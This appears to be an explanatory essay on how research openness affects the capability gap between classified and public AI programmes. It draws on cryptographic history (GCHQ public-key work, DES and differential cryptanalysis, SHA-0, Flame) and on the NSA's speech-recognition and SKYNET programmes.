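# How openness of research and data affects the capability gap between public and classified AI programmes

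## What the gap is, and why openness could widen or narrow it

Governments do some of their research in secret, and many people suppose that at least one of them, usually said to be the United States, has stronger AI than anything the public can use. There is some precedent in cryptography, where secret agencies were years ahead of universities for a time. The strongest known AI systems, however, came from companies that grew out of open research. Staff in a secret programme can read everything that companies and universities publish without having to share their own work, but publishing may also be why public research advances quickly.

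The question of whether the government has something better combines three comparisons, but people usually mean the one between classified and public programmes. A classified programme is AI work whose data, methods or results a government protects by law as secret. A public programme is AI work by companies, universities or open projects that no state has classified, even if the company doesn't disclose its methods. Information that a company withholds for commercial or safety reasons is proprietary. The capability gap between two programmes is the difference in what their systems can do on a given date, measured in scores or in the months the weaker one needs to catch up.

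Another gap lies inside a single company, between the models it has released and its withheld models, which it has built and uses or tests but has not released to the general public. A withheld model may well be a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability known at its date. A government with early access to it would then have a stronger model than the public has, without running a secret programme. A gap can also arise from safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and access rules that stop users from reaching some of a model's abilities. A customer who gets the same model with fewer safeguards can do more with it, even though its underlying capability is the same.

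The remaining gap is between one state's secret programme and another's, and it does not necessarily grow or shrink with the other two. A task force of the US Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed military secrecy. Its members included the physicists Frederick Seitz and Edward Teller. It judged that classification sometimes keeps information from friends more effectively than from potential enemies, and noted how quickly the Soviet Union had learned of the wartime work on nuclear weapons. If so, a secret American laboratory could be well ahead of American universities but level with its rival abroad.

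### What a capable model is made from

Building a capable model takes computing power, data, methods and skilled people. Developers begin with pre-training, a very large training run on general data, and then do fine-tuning, which is smaller training for a particular purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pre-training, such as letting a model use more computing power before it answers. Larger pre-training runs still help, and a shortage of data or energy could slow progress.

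Openness most directly affects methods, and it is a matter of degree. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) gives a scale that runs from the bare idea through concept paper, pseudocode, detailed paper, training data, trained model and source code to the ready-made product. The fewer details researchers share, the more expertise a reader has to supply. Hagendorff designed the scale with misuse in mind, but it works equally well for judging how much a classified programme can gain from public research. A paper gives the programme an idea that its engineers must still make work. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also gives it the results of computation that someone else has already done. Outsiders can learn even from a proprietary model if they can query it, because they can train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

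Both sides can collect public text, but only an intelligence agency has its intercepts and only a company has its customers' records. A model can use this private material without being trained on it, through retrieval, in which the system gives the model documents to read when it answers and doesn't change its parameters. Openness hardly affects how much computing power a programme has, because someone still has to buy the chips, although downloading a model's parameters gives a programme the benefit of the computing already used to train them. Openness affects the supply of skilled people indirectly, by influencing which employers they choose.

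The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences between projects are computing power and data. A state with money and private data might therefore have no objection to open algorithms.

### Reading everything and returning nothing

In 2010, Brian Snow, a retired technical director at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and code-making agency, argued to a panel of academic cryptographers that the secret side had an advantage. "We read what you publish, but we do not publish what we study," he said, according to *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA* (Waters, 2010). Snow, who was speaking for himself, also cited a good budget and staff with doctorates who did nothing but cryptography. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of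 public-key cryptography, added that real signals intelligence raises a whole range of problems that outsiders cannot legally work on.

Classified programmes do follow open research. Aaronson's *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?* describes a 1994 issue of an internal NSA newsletter in which an unnamed agency cryptographer reviews almost every talk at an open 1992 conference. The reviewer found three of the last four sessions "of no value whatever". So the agency spent a skilled person's time on the open literature, including time deciding what to ignore.

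Taken at face value, the argument shows that a secret programme can never be behind, since it has all that the public has and something more. What it leaves out is delay. Suppose that one measures knowledge of methods in months of public progress. Let *w* be the months for which companies keep a new method proprietary before it becomes public, *d* the further months a classified programme needs to put it to work, and *s* the months' worth of advances that the programme has made on its own. Then, very roughly,

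lead of the classified programme = *s* − (*d* + *w*).

If companies withhold a method for six months and the classified programme takes nine more to use it (invented figures), the programme needs fifteen months' worth of its own discoveries just to draw level. When the public field speeds up, the same body of secret work equals fewer months of public progress. The formula is crude because it puts all knowledge on one line and leaves out both computing power and secret advances on problems that nobody outside works on. The withholding time *w* also falls to zero if a company shows the government its proprietary methods. Still, reading everything that is published guarantees the classified programme a lead only if it absorbs the research at once and companies withhold nothing.

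There are reasons to expect *d* to be well above zero. Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort even when its originator explains it freely. Firms also do original research partly to keep up their ability to use what others discover. A programme that only read other people's research would gradually become less able to understand and apply it.

### What secrecy costs the secret side

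Openness may also speed up public programmes. When researchers publish, more people can find their errors and combine their ideas with others, and laboratories duplicate less work. Being able to publish helps public programmes hire, and classified programmes have to offer something else to compete. Bostrom observes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputation. He thinks this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from demonstrating their ability.

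A Defense Science Board task force made the same complaint. It said that classification slows the flow of information within the country's own system and can stifle critical discussion and review. Its best example is that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the decision in 1946 to release wartime research in those fields. This suggests that openness helped but doesn't prove it, because the task force gives no measure of the lead, and electronics also gained new funding and customers in those years. Still, the task force's members had spent their careers around classified work and had little reason to disparage it.

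Patents provide firmer evidence. During the Second World War, the US patent office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, then rescinded them all at once when the war ended. Gross (2023) finds that affected firms shifted their patenting away from the technical classes subject to the orders, an effect that lasted until at least 1960, and that the orders restricted commercialization and impeded follow-on invention. The orders also appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. The parallel with AI is imperfect because the wartime orders kept private inventors' work secret, whereas a classified AI programme today mainly keeps its own work secret while public research continues. The loss should therefore fall more heavily on the classified programme, because outsiders cannot build on its discoveries.

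Secret programmes can make up for some of this by sharing research with each other. The Pentagon's Journal of Defense Research, which the Defense Science Board (1985) reviewed, had published classified research since 1969. Its authors had readers and presumably critics, but only among people with clearances.

### Which openness, and when hiding works

Bostrom reaches different conclusions about different kinds of openness. For science and source code, he thinks a laboratory that chooses to publish more of its basic research probably speeds up the field. A rule forcing every laboratory to do so might speed it up, or might slow it down because firms would lose some of the profits that pay for research. In both cases competitors end up closer together, which makes it harder for the leader to pause for safety work.

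Openness also affects how much a project benefits from being large. Bostrom expects a project's odds of winning to rise more than proportionally with its size if each project must make all the discoveries itself, but roughly proportionally if the winner only adds a last insight to a shared stock. Openness therefore gives a large state programme access to the shared stock but reduces the advantage of its size.

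Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, as long as it does not spill over into other forms of openness. Outside reviewers add more on safety than on capability, because feedback on safety is less objective and developers can more easily deceive themselves about it. The condition about spillover matters because a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more useful to whoever reads the paper. Openness about capabilities, meaning what systems can do and what their makers expect next, lets society prepare. It also makes nationalization more likely by letting a government see when and where to step in, while open science and code make it less likely by leaving less to seize. Bostrom includes data in his list of things to be open about but does not assess it separately. He treats it mainly as an advantage that remains when algorithms are shared.

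All this is reasoning without measurements, and Bostrom calls it tentative. He wrote when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, but he foresaw that a project could start open and close later, on the grounds that its early ideas would have spread anyway.

Computer security offers a better guide to how long a secret lasts once its owner decides to keep it. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft by the legal scholar Peter Swire, compares two hidden defences. A pit covered with leaves catches the first intruder, but the next one walks round it. A hidden camera can film a hundred intruders without any of them learning that it exists. Hiding works when attackers come only once, or learn nothing from an attack, or cannot tell others what they learned. Mass-market software meets none of these conditions, because anyone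 can probe it easily, repeatedly and from anywhere, and then post the results.

In a later article, Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders much |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers much** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: a trade-off, which favours telling selected people |

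Swire was writing about defending systems, so applying his model to AI capability is an inference, though it seems a fair one. An AI system that sifts intercepted messages on an air-gapped network (one with no connection to the internet) resembles the camera, because the people it watches never get to test it. A proprietary method behind a product with millions of users is more like the pit. Classified methods will therefore probably stay hidden longer than proprietary ones, other things equal. The motives also differ. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to Swire's model, treats a firm's wish to beat its rivals separately from security, and a firm may win business by opening up, for instance with an open standard.

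Keeping information secret for a long time can still be a mistake. Outsiders find bugs that insiders miss, and Swire argues that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to hide more than is good for security. The Defense Science Board thought the Pentagon could usefully cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent and keep secrecy mostly for work close to design and production. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and advised against counting on vital information to stay secret for more than one year.

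Aitel (2004), a security practitioner, objected to Swire that computer and physical security differ fundamentally, because people know whether somebody stole their chair today but not whether somebody hacked them. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an agency running a secret programme may believe it is still ahead after a rival has copied its work.

### What outsiders can know

The gap between public models can be measured, at least roughly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a held-out test is a benchmark whose questions developers never see, so they cannot train on them. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Classified systems seldom have published scores. When a government adopts a commercial model, outsiders can sometimes determine the adoption lag, which is the time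 between the model's public release and its use on a classified network. Hagendorff notes that not much can be known about what is not public, and the remaining evidence is indirect.

Declassified documents are the most solid evidence, but they arrive late and the agency chooses which ones to release. At the 2010 panel, Adi Shamir, co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, told Snow that he had searched hundreds of titles from NSA technical journals and found no research on public-key cryptography. He asked whether this showed that the agency had been far behind. In Waters's account, Snow replied that people who invent things in parallel do not always use the same terminology. The titles cannot settle the question, since a topic missing from a released list may be one that nobody worked on or one on which the agency is still withholding work.

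The agency does not choose what a leak reveals, but the leaker's choices also bias the evidence. Leaks favour programmes that somebody found objectionable, they contain nothing after the date of the leak, and internal presentations may make projects look better than they are. In 1970, the Defense Science Board doubted the reliability of much leaked information. Leaks can also confirm what experts had assumed. eWeek's *NSA, Snowden Revelations Not Surprising* (2014) reports that Shamir said the disclosures about NSA surveillance had not surprised him.

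Officials know the most about the gap, but they also have the most reason to distort it. Claiming a lead helps with recruitment and deterrence, admitting a lag helps them get funding, and outsiders can't check either claim. Snow's assertion that the NSA was still ahead therefore calls for caution, as does what officials say about AI on classified networks.

Procurement records show what a government wants and what it agreed to pay, but they are weak evidence of what works, and they omit secret budgets. A purchase suggests what the buyer lacks, though an agency might buy a commercial model for office work and keep a better one elsewhere. Physical traces such as data centres, chip orders and electricity use are harder to fake or hide, but they indicate computing power and reveal very little about methods. They also would not reveal a small programme or one that rents its machines. The absence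 of a giant data centre is therefore strong evidence against a secretly trained frontier model, but very weak evidence against a secret fine-tuned version of a public one.

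## Cryptography, 1970 to 2012: how far secret agencies were ahead

Cryptography is the field where outsiders can best measure how far secret work was ahead of public work, because a few secret discoveries have become public along with their dates. Four episodes between 1970 and 2012 can be compared with the open literature. The dates are approximate because an agency may have known a method before the earliest document it has released, and academics usually have a result for some time before they publish it.

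At the start of this period, there was hardly any open field of cryptography to compare with the secret agencies' work. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), information about cryptography in the United States was largely confined to the NSA until the 1970s, and the market for unclassified products was small.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

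Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key, and armed forces struggled to produce and deliver all their keys. James Ellis worked on this problem at CESG, the communications-security arm of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone thought a shared secret was unavoidable, and that he did too until he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and subtract it at his own end. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the two speakers had agreed on nothing beforehand.

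Ellis's classified report of January 1970 proved that the same was possible for ordinary encrypted messages, using three enormous public look-up tables. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table to get *x*, and sends *x* openly. The sender looks up *x* and the message together in the second table and sends back the result, *z*. The recipient then looks up *z* and *k* together in the third table to get the message. An eavesdropper has the tables, *x* and *z*, but cannot work back from *x* to *k* if the tables are large and random enough. Nobody could build the tables, because even the smallest would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, according to *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008). GCHQ needed a formula that behaved like the tables, and its mathematicians and engineers searched for one from 1970 to 1973 without success.

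Clifford Cocks, who had just joined GCHQ, heard of the problem in the autumn of 1973 and worked out the basis of a solution at home that evening. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes the scheme. The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends the product, *N*, to the sender. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends back the remainder. Anyone who knows the primes can quickly recover the message, but an eavesdropper would first have to factorize *N*, and nobody knew a fast way of doing that.

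Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found another method in 1974. Both parties know a number *x*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *x*ᵃ, and the other picks a secret number *b* and sends *x*ᵇ. They do the arithmetic in a finite number system where it is hard to get from *x*ᵃ back to *a*. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, so both arrive at *x*ᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key.

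In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference, but they had no working scheme. That November they published a key exchange that was essentially the same as Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed in April 1977 with RSA, of which Cocks's scheme is a special case. GCHQ was therefore ahead by almost six and a half years on the idea, nearly three and a half on Cocks's scheme and about two on the key exchange. The last figure is uncertain because Williamson's own write-up dates from August 1976, and the earlier date of autumn 1974 comes from Cocks's timeline.

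GCHQ released its papers only in December 1997, and an agency has an obvious interest in claiming to have been first, but some evidence from outside GCHQ supports its claim. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner from the NSA's history centre, cites an NSA memorandum of 15 October 1976 that describes a top-secret 1974 paper by Williamson and concludes that the method was no longer secret. Diffie accepts the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

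Open researchers also moved faster. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to a working scheme, while open researchers got from Diffie and Hellman's conference paper to RSA in ten months. Publication probably contributed, since any mathematician could read about the problem, whereas Cocks heard of it because his mentor happened to describe it to him. But this is only one comparison, and both results depended heavily on sudden insight.

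### What GCHQ did with the discovery

GCHQ's lead in ideas never became a lead in capability. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency seriously considered using his scheme and concluded, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. The scheme would have needed special hardware and still been very slow. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes for one key exchange.

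GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with its allies, but the NSA was slow to use it too. According to an internal NSA history, each secure telephone that the agency developed in these years had its own key and had to contact a central facility to get a temporary key for the conversation. Public-key methods make this kind of arrangement unnecessary. The STU-II, introduced in 1979, still worked this way, and setting up a call was so awkward that people used it only when they had plenty of time. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier identifies its successor, the STU-III of the 1980s, as the first military device to use public-key cryptography, by which time academics had been publishing on the subject for years.

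Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its significance. He goes too far in saying that the British did not see it as a solution to key management, because both Ellis and Cocks begin their accounts with the burden of managing keys. He seems to be right about digital signatures, which let a recipient check who wrote a message. GCHQ had worried about authentication, but on Cocks's timeline Ellis learned the solution from Diffie and Hellman's first paper of 1976. Ellis also concedes that nobody on the secret side anticipated the knapsack-based schemes that Hellman and Ralph Merkle introduced in 1977, although these turned out to be weak.

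Only people with clearances could read and answer Williamson's note. He had put off writing it partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory, having no proof that his method was secure. He suspected a flaw in one of his own improvements, could not find it, and said he would be grateful if anyone else could. Researchers in the open field did this kind of checking in public. Shamir broke Merkle and Hellman's knapsack scheme in 1982, and others found attacks on careless uses of RSA and developed proofs of security.

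By the time GCHQ released its papers, companies had been selling public-key products for about twelve years, and Netscape had built the method into SSL, its protocol for secure web connections. The British discovery had no effect on any of this. On Cocks's timeline, commercial products appeared around 1985, some eight years after RSA, because the technology had to catch up. Publication in 1973 might so have brought them forward by only a year or two, or hardly at all. GCHQ went without credit for 24 years and had no say in how others used the idea. Ellis met Diffie in 1982 and, according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, admitted only that "you did more with it than we did".

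### Differential cryptanalysis and DES

The longest known lead concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government published for civilian use. An IBM team developed it around 1974 with technical advice from the NSA, and it became a national standard in 1977. The algorithm was public, but the reasons for its design stayed secret until a member of the team explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994).

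DES turns one 64-bit block into another using a 56-bit key. It splits the block into halves and mixes them in sixteen rounds. In each round it combines one half with part of the key using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. It passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four, then shuffles the output and XORs it with the other half. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES, and without them anyone could find the key with simple algebra.

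Differential cryptanalysis recovers the key by comparing pairs of messages:

1. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a fixed pattern of bits and gets the target machine to encrypt both. The machine adds the same unknown key bits to each, so the key cancels out of the difference: (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*. The attacker can therefore follow differences into an S-box without knowing the key.
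2. He works out how often each output difference follows from a given input difference. For any input difference there are 32 pairs of inputs and 16 conceivable output differences, so an even spread would be two pairs for each. Real S-boxes are lumpier. In the first S-box of DES, the input difference 110100 produces the output difference 0010 in 8 of the 32 pairs, and eight of the output differences never occur.
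3. He links likely differences from round to round into a pattern that covers most of the cipher. The pattern's probability is roughly the product of the probabilities at each S-box, so it is tiny, and he has to encrypt a vast number of pairs until one of them comes out with the predicted difference.
4. That pair has probably followed the pattern all the way, which tells him the differences entering and leaving an S-box in the last round. Few inputs fit both. In the example above there are 16, and because the ciphertext shows which message bits went in, they leave 16 of the 64 possible values for six bits of the key. Other pairs leave other sets of candidates, and the true value keeps turning up.

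The IBM team chose the S-boxes to make the third step as difficult as possible. One rule was that no output difference may occur in more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so every S-box that a pattern touches cuts the pattern's probability to a quarter of its previous value or less. Other rules made patterns touch many S-boxes. For instance, if two inputs differ in a single bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, and the shuffling sends those bits to different S-boxes in the next round. Under these rules, most patterns touch an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round.

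That bound doesn't cover patterns that touch three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in between, so the team wrote a separate rule to keep their probability low. The best such pattern gets through two rounds with a probability of 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234. It has to hold for twelve rounds, or six times in a row, which happens about once in 234⁶ (1.6 × 10¹⁴) tries. Eli Biham and Shamir needed about that many chosen messages when they attacked the full DES in the early 1990s.

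Coppersmith stated only in retrospect that the IBM team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974, but the design of DES makes his statement hard to doubt. The designers had tried to suppress the same pattern that Biham and Shamir later described, and the S-boxes are unlikely to have resisted the attack by luck. The S-box tables were public, and Hellman and colleagues worked out several of the design rules in 1976 by reverse engineering. However, the attack that explained those rules did not appear in the open literature until around 1990, which gave the designers a lead of about sixteen years.

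IBM knew the method as well as the NSA, and called it the T attack. After discussions with the agency, IBM withheld the design criteria for DES on the grounds that they would reveal a technique that worked against many ciphers, and so weaken the American advantage over other countries. This secrecy led to years of speculation that DES contained a hidden trapdoor. Schneier gives the NSA more of the credit for the design than Coppersmith does. In *The Legacy of DES* (Schneier on Security, 2004), he says that the agency tweaked IBM's algorithm, which academics later recognized as an improvement, and cut the key to less than half its length. Coppersmith, who helped design the S-boxes, presents the criteria as IBM's. The main weakness of DES turned out to be its short key. In 1998 a machine costing $220,000 could find a DES key in a few days by trying one key after another.

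IBM's designers probably did not have the full linear cryptanalysis attack in 1974. Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric developed it in the early 1990s. It uses simple equations between a cipher's input and output bits that hold slightly too often. It needs less text than the differential attack, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the messages. The designers had checked that no single output bit of an S-box came too close to such an equation. As far as Coppersmith could remember, they had not checked combinations of output bits, a check that would have made DES more resistant. The NSA may have had the attack and kept it from IBM, but nothing in Coppersmith's account suggests so.

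### SHA-0 and Flame

The two later episodes concern hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software that signs a document signs only its fingerprint. If a forger can construct a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, known as a collision, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

The NSA designed a hash function called SHA, which the US government issued as a standard in 1993. In 1995 the government replaced it with SHA-1, which differs only by an extra one-bit rotation in the step that expands the message. The NSA said that the change corrected a weakness and did not say what the weakness was. In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published a collision attack on the original version, by then known as SHA-0, that did not work against SHA-1. They had very likely found what the NSA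 had repaired, three years later. (Schneier dates the rediscovery to 1999 and so counts four years.)

This lead is probably shorter than it would have been if the NSA had disclosed nothing. The agency had to repair a public standard, so anyone could compare the two versions and see where to look for the flaw. The NSA had presumably missed the flaw when it designed the function, so for up to two years it had no lead over the public.

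Flame was espionage software that security researchers discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update, using a forged Microsoft certificate that depended on a collision in MD5, an older hash function. The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer who had helped develop the public attacks on MD5, analysed the certificate and found that its makers had used a kind of collision attack that nobody had published.

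Flame's forged certificate dates from February 2010. Stevens and colleagues had published an attack of the same general type in 2007, and a team that included Stevens had used one in 2008 to forge a certificate authority's credentials. Flame's makers could therefore have forged their certificate with published methods. Their variant of the attack shows that they had capable cryptanalysts of their own, but not when those cryptanalysts found it. If they found it well before 2007, they may have been years ahead of public researchers for a while.

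### Whether the lead shrank

| Discovery | Known in secret by | Public | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6½ years |
| Factoring scheme (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3½ years |
| Key exchange (Diffie–Hellman) | autumn 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | around 1990 | 16 years |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | 1995 | 1998 | 3 years |
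| Collision attack of Flame's type | February 2010 | 2007 | none shown |

Among attacks on ciphers and hash functions, the lead falls from sixteen years in the 1970s to three in the 1990s and none in 2010. But this trend depends almost entirely on differential cryptanalysis. The three GCHQ leads date from the same years as the work on DES, and none was longer than a few years.

Another problem with reading a trend into these dates is that a lead becomes known only when it ends, so recent leads in the table are bound to be short. If an agency had made a discovery in 1995 that kept it ahead for twenty years, nobody compiling the table in 2012 could have included it.

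The table can include only episodes that became public. Ellis writes that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only after secrecy clearly has no further benefit. GCHQ declassified Cocks's work because he was about to speak in public on a related subject and the agency expected awkward questions. Coppersmith explained DES after Biham and Shamir had already published the attack. The NSA had to fix its own standard, and Flame was detected. The table therefore omits discoveries that are still useful to their owners, and most cases in which an agency learned something from a journal, since the agency has no reason to announce them. It shows that secret leads of several years have existed and that at least one lasted well over a decade, but it gives no usable estimate of the typical lead, let alone the present one.

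The growth of the open community is better evidence that the advantage declined. The government got one serious response, from IBM, when it asked for a civilian cipher in the early 1970s, and fifteen submissions from ten countries when it asked for a successor in 1997. Bomgardner quotes the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler, who warned in an internal journal in 1979 that the agency's technical advantage "will certainly be eroded" as others discovered and spread the same ideas.

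Schneier judged in 2004 that the NSA was certainly better than the academic world, because it had more mathematicians, who had worked on the problems for longer. He said no one knew whether it was one year ahead, or five, or ten. He put its lead in the 1970s at two decades, which is slightly too long for DES and much too long for public-key cryptography. He suggested that academics were now perhaps "just a couple of years behind", partly because of a newly published weakness in SHA-1 that he believed the NSA had not known about.

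Later opinions do not narrow the range much. Brian Snow claimed in 2010 that the NSA was still ahead. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks disclosed that the NSA was investing in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities", Schneier thought the agency very probably had techniques unknown to academics, but doubted that they allowed practical attacks on good modern ciphers.

### Why cryptography suited a secret agency

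A discovery in cryptography needed almost no equipment. Ellis had his idea in bed and proved it in a few minutes, and Cocks's note is about a page long. A handful of gifted people could therefore put an agency years ahead without anyone outside noticing. Training a large AI model, however, takes expensive data centres, which are hard to hide.

There were also few specialists, and the agencies employed many of them. Schneier claims that all cryptographic research in the United States before DES took place at the NSA, which is a mild exaggeration because IBM also had a team. Cocks recalls that GCHQ was one of the few places that hired people to do something close to pure mathematics. In AI, by contrast, companies and universities employ most of the leading researchers.

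The NSA's mathematical lead did not depend on a lead in making computers. According to the agency's own history, by the 1970s it "was no longer making computer history", as more of the development moved to industry, and in 1976 it bought a Cray-1 supercomputer from its manufacturer. Buying machines from industry was good enough for cryptanalysis. In AI, a lead in ideas is harder to separate from a lead in computers, because developers often find out whether a training method works only by running it at scale. A long secret lead of the DES kind seems most plausible for ideas that take little computing to test and leave no trace in use, such as a way of making other people's models misbehave.

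## Speech recognition and the SKYNET phone-data programme at the NSA

Cryptographers working in secret needed little more than good ideas. Machine learning also needs examples, and an agency that intercepts telephone calls has examples that outsiders cannot get. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, describe two ways the agency used them. Its voice tools searched recorded speech, partly with software whose makers competed in open tests. SKYNET searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers, a task for which no open test existed.

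### One test for every laboratory

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded speech recognition openly since the early 1970s, according to The Intercept (2015). By 1987 it was running regular tests with the government standards institute now called NIST, using what researchers call the common task method. All participants trained their systems on the same recordings and transcripts. NIST then gave them new recordings but withheld the transcripts. Each laboratory returned the text its system produced, and NIST scored them all the same way.

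The score was the word error rate. A program lines up the machine's text with a correct transcript, a step that Fisher and Fiscus, in *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, describe as the basis of the other measures. It then counts the words that the machine got wrong (substitutions, *S*), left out (deletions, *D*) or added (insertions, *I*). If the correct transcript has *N* words,

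word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

If a caller says "call me at the airport on friday morning" and the machine writes "call me at an airport friday morning please", it has replaced "the" with "an", dropped "on" and added "please". That is three errors against the eight words spoken, an error rate of 37.5 percent. Because added words count as errors, a system that gets some words right can still have an error rate above 100 percent.

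NIST's published results for March 2000 were checked and revised, going from version 1.0 to 1.4 in about five weeks. NIST (2000) lists corrected runs from AT&T and from BBN, a Boston research company, after errors in their first submissions. Williamson's classified note at GCHQ had no outside checking of this kind.

Researchers know the field's progress best from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on set topics. The Switchboard half of NIST's test from 2000 became the standard. It is small, with 2.1 hours of speech from 40 people. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, give most of the history:

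| Year | System | Word error rate on Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| early 2010s | several laboratories, simple neural networks | 12–14% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |

The 1995 and 2004 figures come from other test recordings, so the table gives only a rough trend. It also makes the systems look better than they are, because most of the test speakers appear in the training data. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), which points out this overlap, puts the best published result at 4.3 percent. With corrected reference transcripts the figure falls to 2.3 percent, so by then a good part of the measured error came from mistakes in the transcripts.

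Microsoft and IBM disagreed about how accurately people transcribe speech. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft claimed that its system matched professional transcribers, who had error rates of 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. IBM ran its own trial for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) and measured human error rates of 5.1 and 6.8 percent. It concluded that machines had not yet reached parity on Switchboard and were far from it on CallHome. IBM could dispute Microsoft's claim because both companies had used the same recordings.

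### What the voice tools could do

The leaked record of the NSA's voice tools starts with a commercial product. *Technology to Help Transcribers* (2003), an article in *SIDtoday*, the internal newsletter of the agency's signals-intelligence directorate, reported that the firm Nexidia had completed a model of the sound patterns of Arabic and was working on Asian languages. Such software searches recordings for the sounds of a word without having to transcribe the whole conversation.

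In 2004 the NSA introduced a prototype called RHINEHART, built around Nexidia's off-the-shelf software. SIDtoday's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006) describes the aim as "Google for Voice". Analysts could search months of stored calls for words such as "detonator", or have the system check incoming calls for words on a list. By 2006 more than two hundred analysts had access to some of the agency's tools for searching audio, images and text. The NSA designed a larger system, VoiceRT, to index a million recorded segments a day, and planned to start it in Baghdad in September 2006.

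Five years later, results were still uneven. According to SIDtoday's *How Is Human Language Technology (HLT) Progressing?* (2011), Spanish was the most mature language for speech-to-text, Pashto and Farsi lacked enough training data, and noisy radio recordings seriously degraded results. VoiceRT's successor, SPIRITFIRE, was to offer speech-to-text search and transcripts of two-sided conversations, according to the leaked papers described in Security Affairs' *RHINEHART, VoiceRT, how NSA converted spoken words into text*.

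These are mostly success stories from an in-house newsletter, with no error rates. *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009) is more sober and contains measurements. The SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group, made up of British agencies, prepared it for the Security Service (MI5) in December 2009. GCHQ had used speech-to-text operationally since about 2004, and the group judged that unaided transcripts had not been accurate enough to have any value. Searching for a narrow class of words did work. After adjusting a recognizer to expect digits, GCHQ used it to detect telephone numbers read out by Caribbean drug smugglers, although its error rate was above 100 percent.

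### Ahead, level or behind

When The Intercept published the voice documents in May 2015, its reporter Dan Froomkin wrote that the NSA had secretly been making the same leaps in speech recognition as commercial developers, thanks to its "singular access to astronomical processing power" and its vast archives (passage reprinted in Longreads, 2015).

The British paper suggests that the agencies' methods were level with published research, because the agencies were using the same software as everyone else. The NSA had run BBN's recognizer, Byblos, for at least ten years, and GCHQ had licensed it since 2002. BBN had entered the open tests throughout, and in a 1997 round it came within half a point of the best Switchboard result, according to a table compiled by ISIP, a university speech-research group. The working group called DARPA's evaluations the "main driving force behind technology improvements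 in the field" and thought all the leading systems rested on similar technology. The work also didn't require enormous computing power at that date. The group estimated that building a model took about a year of processor time, or four days on a hundred processors.

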